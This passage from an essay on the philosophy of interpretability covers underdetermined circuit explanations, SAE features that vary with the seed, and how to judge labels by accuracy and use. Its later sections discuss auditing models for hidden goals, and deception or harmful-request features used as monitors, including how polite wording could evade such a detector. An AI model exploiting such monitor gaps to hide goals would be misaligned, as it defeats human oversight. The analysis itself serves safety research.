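On the rival reading, "Mercury is closer to the Sun than Venus" is about Venus and Earth, and it is true because that pair is on the rival list. "Earth is inhabited" is about Mercury and is also true. "Venus is closer to the Sun than Mercury" is false on both readings.

The trick works for any language of this kind. Let p be a permutation of the objects in the world. A name that referred to x now refers to p(x), and a relation that held between x and y now holds between p(x) and p(y). Every sentence keeps its truth value, including sentences like "something is inhabited". With three objects, there are five such alternatives to the ordinary reading, and with ten there are 3,628,799.

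A huge number of different translations can preserve every relation. Fixing what a network's inputs and outputs stand for rules out many of them, but the steps in between can still have more than one interpretation.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the field's own tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively, and they used two strategies:

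- Where, then what: try every circuit, meaning every way of removing neurons and connections, and keep those that still compute XOR perfectly. Then give each remaining neuron a logic gate, such as "and", that fits its activations.
- What, then where: start with an algorithm built from logic gates, look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, and keep the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

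The search that began with circuits found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the search that began with algorithms, the researchers tried only two algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the counts, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

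But these totals overstate the disagreement. In an example from another XOR network, one algorithm computes "not both, and at least one", and another computes "not (both or neither)". The two are logically equivalent, and the mappings place their intermediate steps in the same neurons, with true and false swapped. Méloux and colleagues list them as separate algorithms, but most people would call them two ways of writing one explanation.

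### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers using causal abstraction often rotate a layer's axes before looking for an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if any reversible function φ can replace the rotation. An interchange intervention then computes φ(h) from the layer's state h, replaces some of its entries with the corresponding entries for the source input, and applies φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to the layer's original coordinates.

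They proved that with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
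5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions with values that come from actual inputs. Roughly, it holds because φ can work like a lookup table. Every input has its own state, so φ can map that state to whatever value the algorithm would have computed from the input. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, so the match gives no information about how the network solves the task.

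Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their main test on language models used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one hidden variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a flexible φ, this algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't satisfy the fifth assumption.

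A flexible map can also remove apparent evidence about where a network stores an algorithm's variables. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, rotations matched two of the proposed algorithms much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with a flexible φ.

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs. One of the algorithms tested on the small network stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, though the researchers suspect that their most flexible map wasn't flexible enough. In the language task, a map learned with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. A researcher who had seen only the 100% score could therefore have discovered that the map had memorized the old names by testing it on new ones.

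### Features that depend on a random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If a network had one true list of features and SAEs found it, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired up their features as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

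Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained with different seeds on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 32,000 features on the smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection, but its counterpart in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. An older type of SAE, trained with the λ penalty, had more features in common across seeds.

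But two SAEs can share no features and still describe the same thing. Suppose part of a network's state varies in three dimensions. One SAE might use features along the three axes, while another uses the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to one another. If we allow negative activations, either set can reconstruct any of these states exactly. Yet no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the 0.7 rule the SAEs share no features. Sparsity is meant to decide between such sets, and it favors the first SAE if most states lie along the axes, because the first then needs one active feature for each of those states and the second needs three. If the states are spread evenly through the space, sparsity gives little reason to prefer either.

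Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Many features came back in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. This smaller group still spanned much the same region of activation space from run to run, so the SAEs seem to have divided a shared region in different ways.

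Removing the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions. This suggests that they matter little on ordinary text, though some may still matter on rare inputs.

### Limiting the map and preferring simpler explanations

One response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which are too simple to act as lookup tables. Their results give some support to this restriction. As a Pythia model learned the naming task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start.

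Limiting the map to linear functions keeps causal abstraction from being trivial, but a linear map could miss some concepts, because there is growing evidence that networks encode some of them nonlinearly. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task. Even with a limit on the map, there can be many valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues counted tens of thousands of circuit interpretations that required only a cutoff on each neuron's activation.

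We could also choose the simplest interpretation. If we count the complexity of both the map and the algorithm, a lookup table for every sentence is very complex. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map, and researchers never settled the same question about probes. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. XOR takes one step if "exactly one" is a basic gate, but several if we have only "and", "or" and "not". Networks also don't always work in the way people find simplest. For example, one network did modular addition with sines and cosines.

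Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that good explanations compress what they explain in a way that gives understanding, unlike a zip file. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), compares interpretability methods by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. Philosophers usually count simplicity, scope and unity among these virtues. Such virtues can be good reasons to investigate one interpretation first. For example, if one account of a feature explains both refusals and warnings, and another needs a separate story for each, the unified account is a better place to start. But the network may have two mechanisms, so the unified account still needs to be tested.

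Ayonrinde and Jaburi also defend uniqueness more directly. They say that a network has only one "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. They draw on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true.

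That is a good reason to think a network that handles new inputs well contains some real structure, but a weaker reason to think only one description of that structure is correct, because a restated theory is exactly as successful as the original. Comparing steps with activations also requires a map between them, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

### Charity and natural properties

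Donald Davidson thought that interpreters can't begin unless they assume that a speaker is mostly right and reasonable. By this principle of charity, we should prefer translations on which most of the speaker's beliefs are true. If a unit fires on 97 dogs and three cats, it is right 97% of the time if we label it "dog" and 3% of the time if we label it "cat", so the principle favors "dog".

Taken too far, charity would favor the label "dog or one of these three cats", because under that label the unit never makes a mistake. Davidson wanted to make mistakes intelligible rather than eliminate them, but that aim is hard to turn into a rule for scoring labels. Charity also gives no reason to prefer either reading of the planet language, since both make exactly the same sentences true. Davidson accepted some indeterminacy of this kind and compared it to measuring temperature on different scales.

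Charity is risky in a safety audit. An auditor who assumes a model's aims are mostly reasonable will tend to prefer interpretations on which it has no hidden goal. Even a charitable reading of its beliefs can mislead, because the model may have true beliefs that the auditor thinks are false.

David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that among the meanings that fit how people use a word, the most natural one is correct, all else being equal. Lewis counted properties that mark real similarities among things as more natural than arbitrary collections. "Rabbit" is therefore a better interpretation than "undetached rabbit part", even if both fit the usage. Putnam objected to constraints of this kind, arguing that "words refer to natural properties" is just another sentence, which we can reinterpret like all the others. Lewis answered that a word refers to a natural property because it stands in the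 right relation to that property, whether or not anyone says so.

Lewis's answer seems right to many philosophers, but naturalness doesn't always single out one interpretation. The pairs in the rival reading of "is closer to the Sun than", which look arbitrary, are exactly those that "has a denser atmosphere than" would give, since Venus has a denser atmosphere than Earth, and Earth has a denser one than Mercury. A larger vocabulary makes such coincidences less likely but doesn't rule them out.

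For networks, researchers also need a measurable definition of naturalness, and natural latents are one attempt. Even with a good definition, the most natural label could be wrong about a particular network. If training photographs led a unit to detect "scales or gripping fingers", the more natural label "fish" would hide what the unit responds to.

### Separating restatements from real rivals

Interventions can separate some interpretations that agree on every input. In the second XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe, one circuit has two neurons, which we can call P and Q, just before the output. Two of the interpretations they list read those neurons in the same way:

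| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is true | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are true | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One interpretation says the output is "not P", and the other says it is "Q and not P". Both are right in every row, so both passed. We can tell them apart by running the network with one true input while setting Q to the value it has when both inputs are true. P and Q are then both 0, a combination that ordinary inputs never produce. "Not P" predicts an output of 1, and "Q and not P" predicts 0. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers on ordinary inputs can ignore this difference, but it matters to someone who wants to edit Q or predict what happens if Q is damaged.

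Other pairs from the same circuit don't conflict. The list includes one neuron that computes "not both" with a cutoff of −0.003 and "neither" with a cutoff of 0.321. So the neuron must be most active when neither input is true, less active when one is, and least active when both are. Both labels roughly describe how its activity depends on the number of true inputs, and each is correct at its own cutoff.

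Disagreements about location can be harmless too. In this network, the step "at least one input is true" can be mapped to either of two neurons with perfect interchange accuracy. The network may store that information in both. The claim that only one of the neurons matters would be false, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should justify whatever it leaves out.

We can check whether two interpretations conflict by trying, as logicians do, to define each one's terms in the other's, with the inputs and outputs fixed. If we can do this in both directions, and the definitions still hold when we intervene, the interpretations are restatements of each other, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Restatements are harmless as long as readers know which one they have, since "40 degrees" is a hot day on one scale and a cold one on the other. If we can do it in only one direction, the interpretations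 probably describe the network at different levels, as with molecules and temperature. If we can do it in neither direction, we should look for an input or intervention on which the two predict different results.

Suppose, for example, that a feature is active whenever users of a chatbot tell obvious lies. It might represent "the user is lying" or "the user's claim is unlikely to be true". Most lies in the test set are also unlikely claims, so both labels score well. Researchers could write new conversations in which the two come apart, with an earlier message that lets the model know the truth:

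| New input | "The user is lying" predicts | "The user's claim is unlikely" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible lie | Active | Inactive |
| A surprising truth, told honestly | Inactive | Active |

To test whether a feature represents trust in the user or how common the user's statement is, researchers could turn the feature up during an ordinary conversation and ask the chatbot about each separately. The two labels are competing interpretations, because an auditor who relied on the wrong one would miss every plausible lie.

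If two interpretations lead to the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, an auditor who understood both would lose nothing by choosing either, even if Quine was wrong and only one of them is true. Researchers can check this almost exhaustively in a network with six hidden neurons. In a large language model, they can only search for a case where the predictions differ, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the interpretations are equivalent.

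## Whether an approximate or useful label is correct enough

Almost no label fits its unit exactly. Even with OpenAI's best labels for GPT-2 XL, about a third of the predictions that a neuron would fire were false. If a correct label had to be right about every input, hardly any labels would be correct. The philosopher J. L. Austin raised the same difficulty with the sentence "France is hexagonal", which he thought was good enough for a general but not for a geographer. He thought it was a mistake to insist on calling the sentence simply true or false. "This feature represents deception" may be a rough description of the same kind.

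### One label in two jobs

Suppose researchers test a feature labeled "deception" on 1,000 deceptive messages and 1,000 honest ones. The feature fires on 950 of the deceptive messages and 50 of the honest ones, so the label is right for 95% of the messages that activate it.

This is good enough for estimating how much deception a dataset contains. If a share p of the messages is deceptive and the error rates stay the same, the feature fires on a share

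f = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

If the feature fires on 23% of the messages, about 20% are deceptive. The errors do little harm because nobody needs to know which messages are deceptive.

Now suppose a company uses the feature as an alarm on a million messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive:

| | Messages | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 49,995 |

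Only one alarm in 527 is real. At a minute per alarm, reviewers would need about 835 hours a day. For half the alarms to be real, the feature would have to fire on about one honest message in 10,500, instead of one in 20. The estimate of the total is also unreliable when deception is this rare. If the feature fires on 5.1% of honest messages instead of the assumed 5%, the formula's estimate is 12 times too high.

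The company could still use the feature as a first filter. Suppose a slower check catches 99% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the company runs it only on the 50,090 alarms, and the two checks make independent mistakes, about 94 real alarms and 500 false ones will remain.

The feature's error rates were the same in every job, but whether they were acceptable depended on how common deception was and how serious a mistake was. So accuracy comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the purpose. Researchers can state the error rates and the inputs they tested, so that readers can decide whether the label is accurate enough for their purpose. They should also say what the errors have in common. If all 50 false alarms came from novels about swindlers, the alarm might work well on customer-service chats.

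### Replacing English with a structured language

Some labels are inaccurate because English leaves their predictions vague. *Semantic Regexes*, by researchers at Apple and MIT, offers a small formal language for writing labels instead. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches every form of a word (color, colors, coloring), and a "field" matches anything in a category (red, blue). The explainer can put these in sequence, combine them as alternatives, or restrict them to a context such as politics. A feature that fires on times followed by "p.m." gets the label `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

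The researchers labelled SAE features from two small models, using GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer. The table compares the average scores of the structured labels with those of the better of two English methods:

| Measure | GPT-2, English | GPT-2, structured | Gemma, English | Gemma, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
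| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

On a third set of features, the structured labels scored slightly higher on clarity and lower on everything else. The structured labels had the lower average in 17 of 18 comparisons, so *Semantic Regexes* is generous in describing the two kinds of label as equally accurate. They often beat the other English method, which follows OpenAI's original procedure. Part of the deficit may come from the scorer, which had only a brief description of the language and sometimes misread it.

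The structured labels were more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of a feature's activating text, it produced exactly the same structured label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English methods. These figures overstate the difference in consistency, because two English labels can mean the same thing in different words.

In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, plus a near miss that shouldn't. They did at least as well with structured labels as with English ones on 9 of 12 features. One participant who read an English label about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" took it to cover any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". However, the researchers chose features that both kinds of label described accurately, so the study doesn't measure how often labels are accurate.

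A precise label can also be wrong. For example, a reader given the label "Field: musician" would expect the word "guitarist" to strongly activate the feature, but the feature responds to the names of famous musicians.

### Concepts without a word

Structured labels still use human words, and a unit may respond to something that no existing word covers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should then invent a word. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that looks shared will usually differ in some way. If researchers call a unit the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", reminds them that they still have to find out what it means.

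Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English may capture any machine concept, but they point out that without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also expect machine concepts to move further from human ones as models improve, rather than converge on them, because a system that surpasses people at something probably uses ideas that people lack.

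Hewitt and colleagues recognize that a new word lets people refer to a concept without explaining it. They count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model. To make one, they add a token to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In one trial, they trained a word on the answers that Gemma, a Google model, had rated highest and lowest. When asked for answers that were "extremely good" in this new sense, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. The lower-rated group included a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. By using the word, people learned that Gemma often rates refusals lowest.

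In the follow-up paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model what its new words meant. They tested each answer by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words moved the model's behavior 92% of the way from its default to the training examples. Longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way, and the best single synonyms 39%.

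Some of the synonyms make little sense to people. For a word that meant "in a single sentence", the model produced the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened the answers of Gemini, another Google model. As a label, "lack" is faithful to what the model does with the word but not plausible to a human reader, so anyone who saw it in an audit would misunderstand it.

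### Learning terms that nobody can translate

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that people can learn a term even when their own language has no translation for it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Their phrase "dephlogisticated air" often referred to what we call oxygen, so the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed translating each occurrence separately, as "oxygen" in one sentence and "air enriched with oxygen" in another.

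Kuhn replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that this would use unrelated words where the chemists saw one substance, so a reader couldn't follow their reasoning. "Phlogiston", "element" and "principle" got their meanings partly from one another, and a historian has to learn them together. Kuhn called vocabularies related in this way incommensurable. He also thought Quine's linguist had treated learning a word and translating it as the same task, when someone can learn to use "gavagai" correctly without finding any English word for it.

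Davidson objected that Kuhn used ordinary modern English to explain ideas he called untranslatable. Kuhn answered that such explanations teach the reader some of the old language rather than translate it. This seems right, although a language that has absorbed the old terms can then express the old ideas.

A network's concept might resemble "phlogiston", with a different human counterpart in each context. A label that listed the counterparts could predict the unit's activity well without showing what the cases have in common for the network. Kuhn's account suggests testing instead whether someone who has studied examples can apply the concept correctly to new cases.

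### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero provides the nearest thing to an experiment on this. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activation space and selected candidates in three steps:

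1. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for the sparsest v that satisfies v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's states along the better and worse continuations.
2. They collected positions that exemplified the direction and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in such positions. They kept concepts that this version could learn and apply to the remaining positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
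3. They kept a direction only if they could rebuild it better from states in AlphaZero's games than from states in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

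| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because if each concept's gain is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven.

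The experiment also had no comparison group. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they checked that positions chosen for a concept worked better than random ones, but they didn't do this with the grandmasters, who may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players this strong look for strange moves anyway. But the grandmasters may have learned more than their scores show. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the last round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

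In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move exposed the opposing king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, which fits a lot of good chess. They admit that this description may not capture the idea and suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. For now, the puzzles convey the concept better than the description does. The grandmaster who studied them went from none of four correct to two of four.

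### Judging an interpretation by its use

If a good interpretation can be a rough label, an odd synonym or a set of puzzles, it may seem better to ask what an interpretation can do than whether it is true. Pragmatists would judge an interpretation by whether it improves performance on a task that researchers can score without relying on it. For example, researchers can hide a goal in a model and count how often auditors find the goal.

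This standard avoids much of the circularity of other tests, because a label gets no credit for sounding convincing or for getting a high grade from a language model. Researchers also have to show that interpreting the network works better than a simpler method.

SAEs have often done badly by this standard. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving SAE research lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, an ordinary linear probe on the activations outperformed classifiers built on SAE features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. In December 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and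 give a clear score. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field, alongside an "ambitious" one that still aims at complete understanding.

Other comparisons had similar results. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting was the best way to make a model write about a given concept, and taking the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept was the best way to detect it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAE matched a fully trained one at editing facts. But natural language autoencoders beat other interpretability tools in that year's test with a hidden motive, so not every method fails the standard.

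These results are stronger evidence about how well the tools work than about whether the labels are correct. A probe learns from examples that people have sorted into harmful and harmless, while an SAE has to find its features without such examples. A feature could therefore be correctly labeled "harmful request" and still be a worse detector than a probe. SAEs may also be useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, which probes can't do. Pragmatists can accept this if researchers also find a way to measure how well a method discovers concepts.

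### Success for the wrong reason

A false interpretation can succeed on every task tried so far and still fail on the one that matters. In the 1840s, reformers in London believed that foul air caused cholera. This belief was useful because it led them to clear away filth that did spread disease. But it also led them to flush sewage into the Thames, where much of the city got its drinking water, and this probably made the epidemic of 1848–49 worse.

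A label can fail in the same way. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful request" really responds to violent or crude wording. If 95% of the harmful requests in a test set use such wording and few of the harmless ones do, the feature will look like a good detector. But it will miss a polite request for help with a biological weapon.

*Neologism Learning* contains a mild example, a new word that stood for incorrect answers. One description of the word was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. With this description in the prompt, the model's answers scored higher for incorrectness than the training examples did. But someone who relied on the description would expect nonsense and might overlook a fluent answer that was false.

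Pragmatists can reply that the remedy is to choose better tasks. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared London houses supplied by two water companies, one of which drew from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames. The companies often served the same streets, so their customers breathed the same air. Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of the company with polluted water and 37 among customers of the other. The theory that foul air caused cholera couldn't explain the difference. Researchers can likewise test the "harmful request" feature on polite requests for dangerous help and crude requests for harmless help. Pragmatists can add that people who care about truth also have to find a failed prediction to discover the mistake.

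This reply works when someone can think of the right comparison and count the results. Snow made his comparison because he already suspected the water, and the deaths were on record. Nobody has such a record for the hidden goals of a production model, and the first clear failure might be the disaster the audit was meant to prevent. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of interpretability, and the fidelity of proxy tasks as an open problem.

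When no available task resembles the one that matters, researchers need some other reason to expect a label to hold for that task. The best reason would be evidence of how the network computes the unit and what later layers do with it. If the weights show that the "harmful request" feature depends on particular words, researchers can predict that it will miss a harmful request that is worded politely. A pragmatist can also value this evidence, and can test it by asking researchers to predict a detector's failures.
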